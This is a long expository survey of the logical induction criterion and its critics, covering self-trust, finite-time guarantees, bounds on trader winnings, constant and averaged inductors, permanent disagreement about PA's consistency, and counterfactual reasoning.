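Löb's theorem does not prevent a logical inductor from trusting its own present and future beliefs, because the self-trust theorems concern probabilities and allow small errors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem is an obstacle for agents that must prove their actions acceptable, but not for agents that reason probabilistically. It also sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would keep their properties over time.

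### Trust in the limit, and in the theory

These results are about prices on particular days, which PA can calculate. They do not automatically extend to limiting beliefs. *Logical Inductors that trust their limits* (Garrabrant 2016) shows this with a small change to LIA. The modified program sets every price to 0 forever if it finds a contradiction in PA. It never does, so its prices are unchanged. But PA cannot prove that the program will never find one, and it proves that the limiting price of a tautology is 1 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. The tautology's price therefore tends to 1, while the reasoner's expected value for the limiting price tends to its probability that PA is consistent, which is below 1. Garrabrant asked whether some other logical inductor avoids this. A commenter proposed one, then found an error in the proof and suspected that the construction was broken.

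A logical inductor's trust in PA is similarly limited. It becomes nearly certain that PA has no proof of a contradiction up to a given length, even for enormous lengths, but it never becomes certain that PA has no such proof of any length.

Garrabrant and colleagues admit that being confident a theory has no contradiction up to a given finite length is unimpressive on its own. A program that treats every theory as consistent until it finds a contradiction has the same confidence, but it is wrong about every inconsistent theory whose contradiction it hasn't yet found. A logical inductor does better. If an efficient program generates a list of inconsistent theories, the price on day n of "the nth theory is inconsistent" tends to $1 as n grows, even if the shortest proofs of contradiction are far too long to find by then.

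### When future reasoning may be corrupted

Philosophers call the rule against expected drift the reflection principle. *Superconditioning* (2024) describes it as requiring a Bayesian's present probabilities to be a weighted average of the future ones, and reports wide agreement that it does not hold in general. According to van Fraassen (1995), most of the examples used against it resemble the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would impair his judgement. He would have been foolish to adopt in advance the opinions he expected to have under its influence.

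Briggs argues that someone who is nearly certain to update properly should come close to obeying the principle, and that anyone who expects to update badly has reason to depart from it. Doing so may expose that person to a Dutch book, but Briggs holds that some Dutch books reveal only self-doubt, which is less blameworthy than incoherence.

In the theorems, a logical inductor's "future beliefs" are the values that a mathematically defined program gives for later days. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in a computer running the program, the computer's output changes but those values do not. Ulysses, expecting the sirens to impair his reasoning, could likewise trust the opinions he would reach by continuing to reason as he does now, while doubting that he will actually hold them when he hears the song. To decide how far to trust the opinions he will actually hold, he would need a probability that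 his brain will go on reasoning properly, which the self-trust theorem does not provide.

The theorem also gives no reason to defer to a different logical inductor that has run for longer. Two inductors may settle on different probabilities, such as 20% and 70%, for a sentence that can be neither proved nor disproved from the axioms.

A corrupted supply of proofs is more serious, because a logical inductor's self-trust does not reveal it. Suppose someone adds the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the enlarged theory is consistent, so every theorem above holds for a logical inductor over it. The inductor becomes certain that PA is inconsistent and expects its later beliefs to be even more accurate.

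## What the criterion says about any finite amount of reasoning

The theorems about coherence, independent sentences and self-trust all describe what happens as the number of days goes to infinity. Nobody reasons for that long, and a theorem in *Logical Induction* implies that the criterion requires nothing of a reasoner over any finite period, even its first million days.

### Ruining day 23

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days and one is a logical inductor, the other is too. They call this property closure under finite perturbations. In their example, someone resets all of a logical inductor's prices on day 23 to zero, including the price of 1+1=2, and the result is still a logical inductor. The same holds if someone ruins the prices on each of the first million days.

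The proof shows that a trader who exploits one market can be adapted to exploit the other. Running the same trader in both markets might not work, because its formulas can go on referring to day 23 forever. For example, each day it might buy a number of shares equal to the price of φ on day 23. The adapted trader therefore uses the original market's price wherever a formula refers to a price from day 23. From day 24 on, it places the same orders at the same prices in both markets, so its net worth in one differs from its net worth in the other by no more than a fixed amount, and its gains remain unlimited and its losses limited. The substitute prices have to be written into the trader's program, which is possible if only finitely many of them matter. LIA meets this condition because it gives nonzero prices to only finitely many sentences on any day.

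An attractive side of the theorem is that a logical inductor can recover from any mistake. A Bayesian who gives a claim probability 0 can never raise it again, so the statistician Dennis Lindley recommended reserving 0 and 1 for logical falsehoods and truths. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". The natural extension to mathematics would forbid certainty about any sentence that nobody has yet proved or disproved. A logical inductor can break this extended rule on any finite number of days. It might be certain for a while that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the other four, but it will eventually correct the error.

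### No finite record passes or fails

Nobody can tell from a finite record of prices whether a reasoner satisfies the criterion. However absurd the prices are for the first million days, the whole sequence satisfies the criterion if the reasoner uses LIA's prices from day 1,000,001 on, and fails it if the reasoner prices 1+1=2 at 50 cents from then on. A reasoner could have priced the Riemann hypothesis at 2 cents throughout 2016, despite the evidence for it, and still be a logical inductor.

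Similarly, a thousand tails in a row do not contradict the claim that a coin will land heads half the time in the long run. A statistician who also assumes that the tosses are independent can count those tails as strong evidence against the claim, because a fair coin would almost never produce them. The criterion includes no such assumption and does not make some beginnings more probable than others.

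One can still apply the criterion to a program by proving that its prices will satisfy it, as Garrabrant and colleagues did for LIA. But a program that prints zeros for a million days and then switches to LIA's prices also satisfies it, so such a proof is no reason to believe the prices a program prints today.

### Guarantees for one trader at a time

In *Some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, a critic posting as IAFF User 240 argues mainly that the definition of exploitation is too weak, whether or not anyone can build a practical algorithm that meets it. The definition distinguishes traders who can make unlimited profits from those who cannot, but it does not measure how quickly the market corrects a mispricing that a trader has found.

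The missing information matters when there are many traders. Suppose each trader on an infinite list looks for a different flaw in the prices. In a logical inductor, each flaw eventually shrinks to less than a cent, but there may be no day by which all of them have. For example, if the first flaw takes one day to shrink that far, the second takes two days, and so on, then some flaws are still larger than a cent on any given day. Mathematicians call the weaker property pointwise convergence and the stronger one uniform convergence.

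On day n, LIA uses only the first n traders on its list, so by any given day only finitely many traders have influenced the prices. Someone who knows only that a market is a logical inductor cannot tell whether the trader that would exploit a particular flaw has joined yet. IAFF User 240 concluded that being told a reasoner is a logical inductor "tells me nothing about its finite-time properties".

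The critic, IAFF User 240, compared two ways of finding where a smooth function equals zero. Newton's method uses the function's slope to improve each guess, and under suitable conditions it approaches the answer quickly. The other method tries every fraction in an arbitrary order. It also gets arbitrarily close eventually, so it meets the technical standard, but it doesn't do what anyone wanted from it. IAFF User 240 thought that going through all possible traders in an arbitrary order was more like the second method.

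Suppose LIA were modified to stop adding traders once it had 10^100 of them. The modified program would no longer be guaranteed to satisfy the criterion, but no human would ever see it print a different price from the original.

As a defender of the paper pointed out, the shortened program keeps more of LIA's good behaviour than one might expect. For example, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if an efficient program generates a list of theorems, a logical inductor's price for the nth one on day n approaches a dollar as n grows. Their proof needs only one trader to bring these prices within one cent of a dollar. If that trader is among the first 10^100, the shortened program's prices will also come that close. This is a fair defence of LIA but a weaker one of the criterion, because the good behaviour comes from particular traders on the list, and the shortened program has it without relying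 on the criterion.

### Is this normal in learning theory?

The same defender replied that half of theoretical computer science consists of results about the long run. One example was a learner that picks, from some class of hypotheses, the one that makes the fewest errors on the data so far. If the class is not too flexible, as measured by its VC dimension, the learner's choice approaches the best hypothesis in the class as data accumulate. Picking the best neural network this way is computationally intractable in general, but a theorem about an impractical method can precede a practical one. Training networks by many small adjustments works well in practice, though at the time of the discussion nobody could fully explain why.

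The example makes logical induction look somewhat better than it should, because the theorem about VC dimension includes a formula for how much data is enough. The two sides went on to discuss a closer parallel, a learner that chooses from an endless series of increasingly flexible classes, such as polynomials of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on. The amount of data it needs depends on how far along the series a good hypothesis lies, so no single amount is always enough. Bayesian learning is also slow when the correct hypothesis started with a low probability. Some delay is unavoidable, because no learner can tell apart two hypotheses that make the same predictions until day one million before that day arrives.

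Another participant thought logical induction was in a worse position than these examples. An algorithm that takes n^12 steps is encouraging because someone may well improve it. But if a problem is known to have no polynomial-time solution, few people would take an exponential-time algorithm as a sign that a practical one is coming. The participant argued that logical induction faces a similar barrier, but one that limits what programs can compute at all, not just how fast.

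### No program can say how long to wait

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any logical inductor over PA, no program can output, for every sentence φ and every margin ε, a day after which φ always costs more than 1 − ε dollars if PA proves φ.

If a program could compute f, another program could use it to decide whether any given sentence φ is a theorem, by running two searches side by side.

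1. The first search looks for a PA proof of φ.
2. The second looks for a whole number b and a day n later than f(φ, 1/b) on which φ costs no more than 1 − 1/b dollars.

If φ is a theorem, the first search succeeds and, by the definition of f, the second never does. If φ is not a theorem, the first search never succeeds. But logical inductors are non-dogmatic, so the limiting price of φ is below a dollar, and the second search eventually finds a late day on which the price is too low. Exactly one search succeeds in each case, and we can tell from which one whether φ is a theorem. No program can decide that for every φ, so no program can compute f.

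The participant who drew the comparison with exponential time gave a similar argument about limiting beliefs in general. Suppose a program could calculate how long to wait until any given price was within 25 cents of its limit. It could then wait that long and sort sentences by whether their price was above 50 cents. Every theorem would be above and every refutable sentence below, but no program can separate the two.

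This second argument applies to any computable reasoner whose probabilities approach 1 for every theorem of PA and 0 for every sentence PA refutes, not only to logical inductors. One example is a reasoner that assigns probability 1/2 to every sentence until it finds a proof or disproof. Eisenstat's untrollable reasoner is another. Since all such reasoners have an uncomputable waiting time, it is no reason to prefer another definition of good reasoning.

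Prices still have some use before they reach their limits. When an efficient program generates a list of theorems, the price of the nth one on day n approaches a dollar, often long before its proof appears. But the theorem that guarantees this gives no bound on how large n must be for the price to be close to a dollar, and no program can compute one from the list in general. If a program could, running it on the list φ, φ, φ, … would give a value for f(φ, ε).

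### What one could reasonably ask for

A further reply in the discussion accepted that the guarantees are pointwise but held that this is about as much as anyone could ask. A single efficient trader can look for incoherence among a set of sentences that grows every day, try many strategies for finding proofs, and bet on a growing collection of statistical patterns. The market must eventually stop losing money to this trader, so it must do reasonably well on all these things together, though still only eventually.

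A reasoner shouldn't be expected to meet a single deadline for all traders, meaning a day after which no trader could increase its money by more than, say, 1%. This is because traders can have answers written into their programs. If a reasoner cannot tell apart the 1,000 possibilities for three remote digits of pi, it will price a $1 bet on each at about a tenth of a cent, and a trader with the right digits built in can turn one dollar into a thousand. However late the deadline, some digits are remote enough for this to work, so the reasoner isn't at fault for missing it.

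The critic took the difficulty of getting uniform results as a sign that the framework posed the problem wrongly. The notions of efficient trader and exploitation were new in 2016, so they are as open to criticism as any other part of the proposal. The objection is reasonable, but it would be stronger if there were an alternative framework that did better.

### Counting mistakes instead of dating them

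A guarantee can be uniform without setting a deadline. Learning theorists often prove limits on how many mistakes a learner will ever make, without saying when it will make them. The reply suggested asking for a similar limit here, given by a simple rule that states the most each trader can ever win.

LIA comes with such a rule, although the 2016 paper does not state it. One gets it by combining steps in the proof that LIA works. The combined trader, which includes trader k with a budget of b dollars at 1/2^(k+b) of its normal size, never gains more than a dollar, and the others in it can lose at most $2. The scaled-down winnings of trader k therefore cannot exceed $3, and at full size, counting from day k, when it joins,

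winnings ≤ 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars.

For trader 5 with a budget of $3, the limit is 3 × 256, or $768. Suppose this trader buys shares in provable sentences for 90 cents or less, and waits for each proof before buying again. It gains at least 10 cents a share, so it can profit from at most 7,680 mistakes of this size, which could be spread over any length of time.

The limit grows very quickly down the list. For trader 100 with a budget of $1, it is about 7.6 × 10^30 dollars, which is no protection in practice. In effect, a trader's place on the list determines how much money it starts with, and a trader that starts with very little has to multiply it many times before it noticeably affects market prices.

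### Does the limit belong to the criterion?

The limit on winnings is a property of LIA and does not follow from the criterion. For example, if a trader buys one share of "1+1=2" every day, its winnings have some upper limit in each logical inductor, but no single limit holds for all of them. To exceed a proposed limit of a trillion dollars, we can take LIA and set the price of that sentence to zero on the first two trillion days. The trader then wins two trillion dollars, and the altered market is still a logical inductor by closure under finite perturbations. The same method works for any other proposed limit.

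The definition could include the limit explicitly. Given a list of all efficient traders, it would require that trader k, with a budget of b dollars and trading only from day k, never be more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars ahead in any plausible world. LIA meets this stricter condition if it uses the same list. Any market that meets it also satisfies the original criterion, because a trader that exploited the market would be on the list and would eventually exceed its limit.

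Unlike the original criterion, this one can rule out a finite record. Suppose a market prices "1+1=2" at zero, and the trader that buys one share a day is fifth on the list. With a budget of $1, its limit is $192. It starts buying on day 5 and has 193 shares by day 197, so the market fails on that day. If the same trader were fiftieth on the list, the market could keep the price at zero for nearly seven quadrillion days before failing. Whether a finite record meets the stricter condition therefore depends on the list, which is arbitrary unless there is some reason to put certain traders first.

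IAFF User 240 had allowed that the criterion plus some further condition might pick out a promising class of algorithms, in which case the further condition would be "very important". The obvious candidate is simplicity. One could write the traders as programs in a fixed language, impose time limits, and give the most starting money to those with the shortest programs. Solomonoff's predictor treats hypotheses in much the same way, and changing the programming language changes its probabilities by at most a constant factor. It is less clear that logical inductors built on different languages would resemble each other, since translating a program also changes how long it takes to run. The participant who proposed ordering traders by program length did not know whether they would.

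A list of traders could also reflect knowledge of a particular field. People who fit curves to data try low-degree polynomials first because most quantities they measure vary smoothly. A reasoner about number theory might likewise start with traders that use the density of primes. Such a reasoner could do well early on, but that would be because someone chose its traders well.

### Running time

The number of days a market needs to reach good prices means little unless we also know how much computation each day takes. A market that keeps only some of a logical inductor's days appears to learn faster, but only because each of its days contains far more computation.

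Garrabrant and colleagues give no figure for LIA's running time. They call it "underspecified" because it depends on the order in which the program lists traders and rational numbers. They chose definitions to make the theorems clear rather than the program fast. As a research problem, they suggest measuring the tradeoff between how long a logical inductor takes to compute each day's prices and how many days its prices take to settle.

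LIA searches for prices by trial and error, which can take an enormous amount of computation. If the combined order involves just 20 sentences, there are about 10^40 ways to price them in whole cents, and checking one list of prices can mean valuing the order in more than a million worlds. Whole cents also soon become too coarse, because the amount the combined trader is allowed to gain halves every day.

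The halving method Vovk and colleagues used for a single event does not work the same way for many sentences at once, because changing one price can change the orders for all the others.

### What a practical version might look like

In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues sketched an experiment using a limited field of reasoning and a collection of very fast traders, whose running time is constant or grows in proportion to n. Researchers would look for approximately stable prices with a standard method such as gradient descent, which improves a guess in many small steps. They would then check whether the prices come to respect the logical patterns in that field. Garrabrant and colleagues regarded the outcome as an open empirical question.

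Practical methods that combine the forecasts of many experts often work well, even though no program can run Solomonoff's ideal version, and this gave some grounds for optimism. Logical induction adds the idea that an expert need not forecast anything. For example, a trader can profit whenever φ and not-φ together cost less than a dollar, without knowing what φ means. Each such expert makes one small correction to the shared prices, and many corrections together might produce beliefs that no single expert could have formed.

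Even the participant who defended the pointwise guarantees doubted that a practical algorithm would look much like a logical inductor. Continuity ensures that stable prices exist but does little to help find them, and a designer would need a very good reason to build a program that has to run quickly around such a difficult search. The same participant thought it misleading to compare the traders to groups of forecasting experts, and saw the traders as a way to specify which patterns the market must learn.

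A successful experiment would not show that the criterion itself is useful in practice. No market that computes its prices in polynomial time can satisfy the original criterion, so a fast program could satisfy at most a version with weaker traders. Even that version would allow any prices during the first hour, so if the program made good predictions after an hour, they would come from its choice of traders and its method of combining them.

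## Test cases: which reasoners the criterion excludes and which it admits

The criterion admits some foolish reasoners, because a logical inductor can have absurd prices on any finite number of days. It also excludes some reasoners that look sensible, the most surprising being one that holds from the first day the beliefs a logical inductor only approaches in the limit.

### Starting with the final answer

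*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, a forum post by the pseudonymous Diffractor, argues that a trader can exploit any prices that stay the same every day. If so, the criterion excludes even a reasoner who starts with an inductor's limiting beliefs and never changes them. Those beliefs are coherent, give every theorem probability 1 and never rule out an independent sentence, so such a reasoner would seem to have nothing left to learn from proofs.

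No program can compute an inductor's limiting beliefs over PA, so they don't meet the definition of a market, which requires computable prices. Exploitation can also be defined for uncomputable prices, and Diffractor argues that a trader can exploit the limiting beliefs.

The proof uses symbols b₁, b₂, b₃, … for the bits of a data stream, with no axioms about them. The stream can begin with any of 2^m strings of m bits, and each possible beginning corresponds to a sentence. Exactly one of these sentences is true, so their prices must add up to a dollar. Otherwise a trader could make a riskless profit every day by buying or selling the whole set. The cheapest sentence therefore costs at most 1/2^m dollars.

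The trader works through all the strings in order of length. Each day it sells whatever it bought the day before and spends up to a dollar on the next string, buying at most 2^m shares if the string has m bits. Because prices never change, each sale returns exactly what the shares cost, and the trader never has more than a dollar at risk.

| Bits in the string | Cheapest string costs at most | Shares the trader buys of it | Net worth if that string is correct, at least |
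|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 cents | 2 | $1 |
| 5 | 3.125 cents | 32 | $31 |
| 10 | about 0.1 cents | 1,024 | $1,023 |
| 20 | about 0.0001 cents | 1,048,576 | $1,048,575 |

The trader exploits the market because its best case grows without limit while its worst case stays at −$1. This growth can even happen within a single world, the one that follows the cheaper of the two one-bit strings and then the cheaper continuation at every later step. The price at least halves each time, so the trader's net worth in that world eventually exceeds every figure in the last column.

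For PA, Diffractor built the tree from statements about the consistency of PA and of stronger theories. A commenter pointed out that some combinations of these statements are impossible, because if PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent" is consistent, then so is PA. The commenter proposed using self-referential sentences instead, to keep every branch possible.

This trader cannot exploit a logical inductor because the inductor's prices are still changing. Shares bought today may be worth less tomorrow, and the losses on resale can add up. Every price settles eventually, but there is no day by which all have settled, and the trader keeps moving on to longer strings.

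### What should count as a profit

Diffractor concluded that the criterion is too strong. It seems to restrict how prices move toward their limit, when one might have expected it to restrict only where they end up. Diffractor separated the demand that no trader can profit in every possible world from the demand that the market never prices anything so low that a buyer could win without limit in some possible world. Diffractor located the flaw in the second demand and suggested two ways to weaken it.

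- Unlimited gains should count only if they occur in a set of worlds with positive probability. The single world in the proof has no finite description. If a program could list its bits, uniform non-dogmatism would keep the prices of its opening strings above some fixed minimum.
- The trader's net worth should have to grow towards infinity and stay high. In the proof it is −$1 on most days, with an occasional spike on a day when the trader happens to hold the correct string.

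Neither change is enough alone. The trader goes through every string, so in any world it holds the correct string of each length for one day. Its spikes are therefore unlimited in every world except those that individually have positive probability. Those worlds do not account for all the probability, because an inductor's limiting beliefs keep some weight on the hypothesis that the bits are random.

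The commenter on Diffractor's post sketched a different trader to show that the second change also fails to admit constant prices. This trader looks for sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … such that the combination of the first n costs at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, and spends 1/2ⁿ dollars on it. If a choice turns out to be too expensive, the trader sells the affected shares for what they cost and tries another sentence. In the end it has spent at most a dollar and holds at least one share of each combination. If all the sentences are true, its net worth grows to infinity and never falls back.

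Together, however, the two changes admit an inductor's limiting beliefs, if we measure probability by those beliefs. At constant, coherent prices, every set of bets has an expected profit of zero. So if a trader can never be more than a dollar in debt, the probability that it is at least $99 ahead on a given day is at most 1%, and the probability of at least $999 is at most 0.1%. The probability that its net worth grows to infinity is therefore zero.

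This combined test seems closer to the ordinary idea of losing money through bad beliefs. Diffractor's trader sells each ticket back the next day for the price it paid, and calling the seller irrational because a ticket might have been a winner while the trader held it is odd. This case is good evidence that the original criterion is not necessary for good reasoning in general. It matters less for computable reasoners, who could not adopt an inductor's limiting beliefs over PA anyway.

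### Methods that work for every supply of proofs

In response to Diffractor's result, Demski recalled unpublished work that he credits mostly to Eisenstat. They had a weaker criterion that admits constant beliefs, because a trader has to actually make the money to count as exploiting the market. Demski gave only this basic idea of the definition. He also recalled a theorem that if a rule for turning any record of proofs into prices meets the weaker criterion for every deductive process, it also meets the original one for every deductive process.

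Demski concluded that *Logical Induction* should have defined this universal property, since a market that meets the criterion for a single deductive process may do so because of what its designer knew in advance. On this view, it makes little difference whether one uses the weaker or the stronger criterion, since both classify the methods that matter in the same way.

Random bits show why universality makes a difference. Suppose a market treats every bit as a fair coin toss and prices each string of m bits at 1/2^m dollars forever. If the deductive process never releases any of the bits, this market passes the combined test above. It fails the original criterion, because a trader can buy a share of "the first n bits are all 0" on each day n. The shares cost less than a dollar in total, and if every bit is 0, the trader is more than n − 1 dollars ahead after n days. If the process instead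 releases one bit a day, always a 1, the market fails even the combined test, because a trader who pays 50 cents each day for a share of "the next bit is 1" makes 50 cents a day in actual payouts, so a method that passes with every process has to learn from what the process releases.

Demski stated the theorem from memory and warned that it might need further technical assumptions. In another comment he described the two criteria as equivalent whenever the inductor is computable, but added that this was not quite adequate. For the combined test, at least, some further assumption is necessary, as the following program shows. It uses coin-toss prices until the process releases its first sentence, then switches permanently to LIA's prices. On day n it prices only sentences of up to 2ⁿ symbols, so traders cannot use its early prices as an endless table of answers. If the process ever releases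 anything, the program's prices differ from LIA's on only finitely many days, and the program is a logical inductor. If the process never releases anything, the program keeps its coin-toss prices, which pass the combined test but fail the original criterion.

The gap closes if winnings have a limit that is the same for every process, as they do under LIA. Suppose a trader with a given budget can never be certain of being more than K dollars ahead, whatever the process releases. Then its hypothetical gains cannot exceed K either. If they did on some day in some plausible world, another process could release the same sentences up to that day and then confirm the facts of that world. The method would have set the same prices up to that day, so the trader's hypothetical gain would become certain.

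### Averaging two inductors

People often average the answers of two good forecasters, but the average of two logical inductors over the same process need not be a logical inductor. *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* shows this with a counterexample, answering a question Eisenstat asked. By contrast, the average of two coherent sets of probabilities is always coherent.

Let the first inductor be any logical inductor over PA, and let φₙ be true exactly when this inductor's day-n price for φₙ is below 50 cents. As with other sentences of this kind, that price approaches 50 cents as n grows. Suppose we build a second inductor in the same way as LIA, but protect it against all traders allowed enough time to calculate the first inductor's prices. These include all polynomial-time traders, so the second inductor is also an ordinary logical inductor. *Logical inductors contain logical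 inductors over other complexity classes* makes the same point, that protection against stronger traders includes protection against weaker ones.

Some of the stronger traders can compute whether φₙ is true, so the second inductor's price for φₙ must approach $1 when φₙ is true and $0 when it is false.

| On a late day n | φₙ true | φₙ false |
|---|---|---|
| First inductor's price | about 50 cents | about 50 cents |
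| Second inductor's price | about $1 | about 0 |
| Average price | about 75 cents | about 25 cents |
| Trader's order | buy one share | sell one share |
| Trader's gain | about 25 cents | about 25 cents |

The trader doesn't need to know anything about the sentence, because it can infer the answer from the average price. Ordering 4p − 2 shares at a price of p dollars is enough, and the size of the order varies continuously with the price. If the trader waits for each proof before betting again, its risk stays bounded while its profits grow without limit.

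Excluding the average seems right. Late in the sequence, every φₙ that the average prices near 75 cents is true, so the average is badly calibrated. Anyone who compared the two forecasters' records on these sentences would stop giving them equal weight. Averaging preserves coherence, but the criterion requires learning from a track record, which coherence alone does not.

The counterexample depends on one inductor being much stronger than the other. A commenter asked whether averages would still satisfy the criterion if traders who see both markets' prices could exploit neither market, but the discussion left this unanswered. Another comment pointed out that most weighted averages of two different sets of limiting beliefs cannot be the limit of any logical inductor, because there are uncountably many such averages but only countably many programs to compute inductors. This leaves open whether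 averages with computable weights, such as one half each, are always limits of inductors.

### Reasoners who never agree

Two logical inductors over PA must eventually agree about every sentence that PA can prove or refute. They can disagree forever about independent sentences, and a small change to LIA shows how much they can disagree.

Let φ be the sentence "PA is consistent", and suppose we want its price to settle at 1 cent. We add one extra trader to LIA's combined trader, at full size and without a budget. At a price of p dollars, it orders 0.01 − p shares of φ, so it sells whenever the price is above 1 cent. If we weight the case where φ is true at 1% and the case where φ is false at 99%, each day's order raises the trader's average net worth by (0.01 − p)² dollars. For example, at a price of 51 cents the trader sells half a share, which loses 24.5 cents if φ is true and gains 25.5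 cents if φ is false. The weighted average gain is 25 cents, or 0.5² dollars.

As in the original program, the whole combination gains at most $1 in any plausible world and the other traders lose at most $2, so the extra trader can never be more than $3 ahead. Since φ is independent, its truth and its falsity both always remain plausible, so the weighted average of the extra trader's gains in the two cases can't exceed $3 either. The squared gaps between the price and 1 cent therefore add up to at most 3, so the price converges to 1 cent and is more than 10 cents away from it on at most 300 days. The extra trader can lose no more than $297, which limits what the others can win from it, so the market is still a logical inductor.

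The criterion therefore admits a reasoner who, after unlimited thought, is 99% confident that PA is inconsistent. With a target of 99 cents, the same construction gives a reasoner who has access to the same proofs but is 99% confident that PA is consistent.

Whether a definition of rationality should allow two reasoners to disagree permanently about an independent sentence depends partly on the sentence. For Euclid's fifth postulate, permanent disagreement seems harmless, because there is no single fact for the reasoners to disagree about. Bayesians also accept that people may start with different priors, and no later proof will force these reasoners to agree on an independent sentence. But most mathematicians think that PA is in fact consistent and that they have good reasons to believe it, so assigning its consistency a probability of 1% would look like a mistake to them.

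The mistake would have almost no visible effects, because both reasoners become nearly certain that any given search for a contradiction will fail, and the pessimist's remaining doubt concerns only worlds with non-standard numbers. But this case raises more serious doubt about whether the criterion is sufficient than bad beliefs during the first million days do, because the pessimist holds its opinion even in the limit.

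In his 2016 post *Universal Inductors*, Garrabrant asked whether such disagreements are limited. He considered logical inductors that assign probabilities to infinite strings of bits without receiving any proofs. He asked whether, for any two of these with limiting beliefs P∞ and P′∞, there is a constant ε > 0 such that P′∞(σ) > ε × P∞(σ) for every finite string σ. The constant could differ between pairs, so a positive answer would still allow the disagreement about PA. But the two reasoners' probabilities would then differ by at most a constant factor across all strings, and by standard results about Bayesian learning, each would expect their predictions to converge as they saw more of the same data.

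*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) criticises logical induction as "theory-dependent" because it does not explain why a reasoner should trust one formal theory over another. The paper suggests that, ideally, a reasoner would trust good theories because they make a lot of money on the market. In the usual setup, the deductive process supplies the theorems of PA, and the criterion forces the reasoner to accept them whether or not PA deserves trust.

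Universal inductors partly answer this, because their bits can be matched with sentences and the same inductor can then be conditioned on either PA or ZFC. *What are universal inductors again* gives a construction that treats bits no trader has yet considered as fair coin tosses. Before conditioning, the inductor assigns a probability to each theory's axioms, and uniform non-dogmatism keeps that probability above zero if the theory is consistent. But its size depends on which traders have the most money, so two universal inductors can assign different probabilities to ZFC's axioms, just as two inductors over PA can assign different probabilities to PA's consistency.

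## Choosing what to think about, counterfactual reasoning and old evidence

Garrabrant and colleagues count decision rationality (desideratum 15 of 17) as unmet and are unsure whether the criterion meets the desiderata on reasoning from a false supposition (16) and using old evidence (17). Leaving these out is a flaw in the criterion only if they are matters of belief. Some of them may belong to a theory of action, which covers what to do given one's beliefs.

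### Directing thought to a question

Someone curious about Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, can decide to work on sentences that might imply or refute it. Garrabrant and colleagues see no obvious way to make LIA do the same. Each day it assigns probabilities to whatever sentences its traders bet on, and nobody can mark one of them as more important.

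The logical induction criterion takes the deductive process as given, so it does not require a good choice of what to think about. One process might release the theorems of Peano arithmetic in order of proof length, and another might search first for theorems about sums of primes. A market can satisfy the criterion relative to either process, and the criterion does not rank the two. Anyone who wants an inductor to concentrate on Goldbach's conjecture has to choose the process or the traders for that purpose.

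Savage asked in 1967 for a version of probability theory that takes the cost of thinking into account. A logical inductor can supply part of what such a theory needs. The earlier reasoner prices φ at 60 cents and expects the price next year to be either 90 or 30 cents, with equal probability. Suppose someone offers it a ticket on φ for 70 cents. If it has to answer now, it should decline. If it can think for a year first, it will buy the ticket if its price for φ rises to 90 cents, for an expected gain of 20 cents, and decline if the price falls to 30. The year of thought is worth 10 cents on average, so the reasoner should wait only if thinking for that long costs less than 10 cents.

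A logical inductor has the kind of beliefs used in this example. Comparing the 10 cents with the cost and choosing whether to think is a decision like any other, so most of desideratum 15 belongs to a theory of action. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a similar division, in which a separate algorithm allocates computing time and uses a partly trained inductor to identify facts that are probably related to the conjecture. Sometimes the best use of the time would be to train the inductor further. They call these ideas purely speculative.

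### What would follow from a falsehood

Fermat's last theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A mathematician who was asked in 1993 what would follow if the theorem were false would have said that some elliptic curves (curves given by a certain kind of cubic equation) lack a technical property called modularity, which many people expected all of them to have. Since the theorem was proved in 1994, assuming it is false leads to a contradiction, and a contradiction implies everything (the principle of explosion), so it is now correct to answer that 1 would equal 2. Garrabrant and colleagues find the answer about elliptic curves more reasonable, and mathematicians rely on answers of that kind whenever they refute a conjecture by working out what it would imply.

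A logical inductor answers such questions with conditional probabilities, which are ratios of prices. With invented prices, the two dates might look like this:

| | Before the proof | Once the prices reach zero |
|---|---|---|
| Price of "Fermat's last theorem is false" | 10 cents | 0 |
| Price of "it is false and a non-modular curve exists" | 9.8 cents | 0 |
| Price of "it is false and 1=2" | 0.01 cents | 0 |
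| Probability of a non-modular curve, if it is false | 98% | 100% |
| Probability that 1=2, if it is false | 0.1% | 100% |

The figures of 100% come from a convention. Zero divided by zero is undefined, so Garrabrant and colleagues set the conditional probability to 1 in that case and mention the principle of explosion as a possible justification.

Before a theorem is proved, the inductor has to price sentences that would make the theorem false. Garrabrant and colleagues think those prices are probably reasonable if the proof takes a long time to find, but they have not proved this. Their result on adding an axiom does not help, because adding an axiom that the theory refutes makes the enlarged theory inconsistent, and every market satisfies the criterion over an inconsistent theory.

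Traders also have no reason to correct a bad price for φ given ψ when ψ is false, because a bet on φ given ψ then earns nothing. *Counterfactual Induction*, a forum post, points out that distorting such a price is extremely cheap. If ψ costs a millionth of a dollar, a trader can buy a thousand shares of "φ and ψ" for at most a tenth of a cent. Because inductors learn to recognise families of false sentences early, ψ may be that cheap long before anyone refutes it.

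The post proposes judging consequences by proof length. Suppose the shortest refutation of "Fermat's last theorem is false" takes a million lines. If we also assume that every elliptic curve is modular, we might reach a contradiction in 50,000 lines, because most of the original refutation proved facts about modularity. On the supposition that the theorem is false, the claim that every elliptic curve is modular then gets a value of at most 50,000/1,000,000, or 5%, and its negation gets at least 95%. The claim that 1=2 leads to a contradiction within a few lines, so it gets a value near zero. These are the answers we would have given in 1993, and the method still gives them after the theorem was proved in 1994.

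The drawback is that the values no longer obey the laws of probability. The post gives an example with four events, exactly one of which must happen, where every group of one, two or three events has a value of one half. Under any probability distribution, the prices of the four claims of the form "one of these three events will happen" would add up to $3. Their values add up to only $2, so a trader could keep selling them at a profit. The post also could not show that all the rules proposed for these values are consistent with each other.

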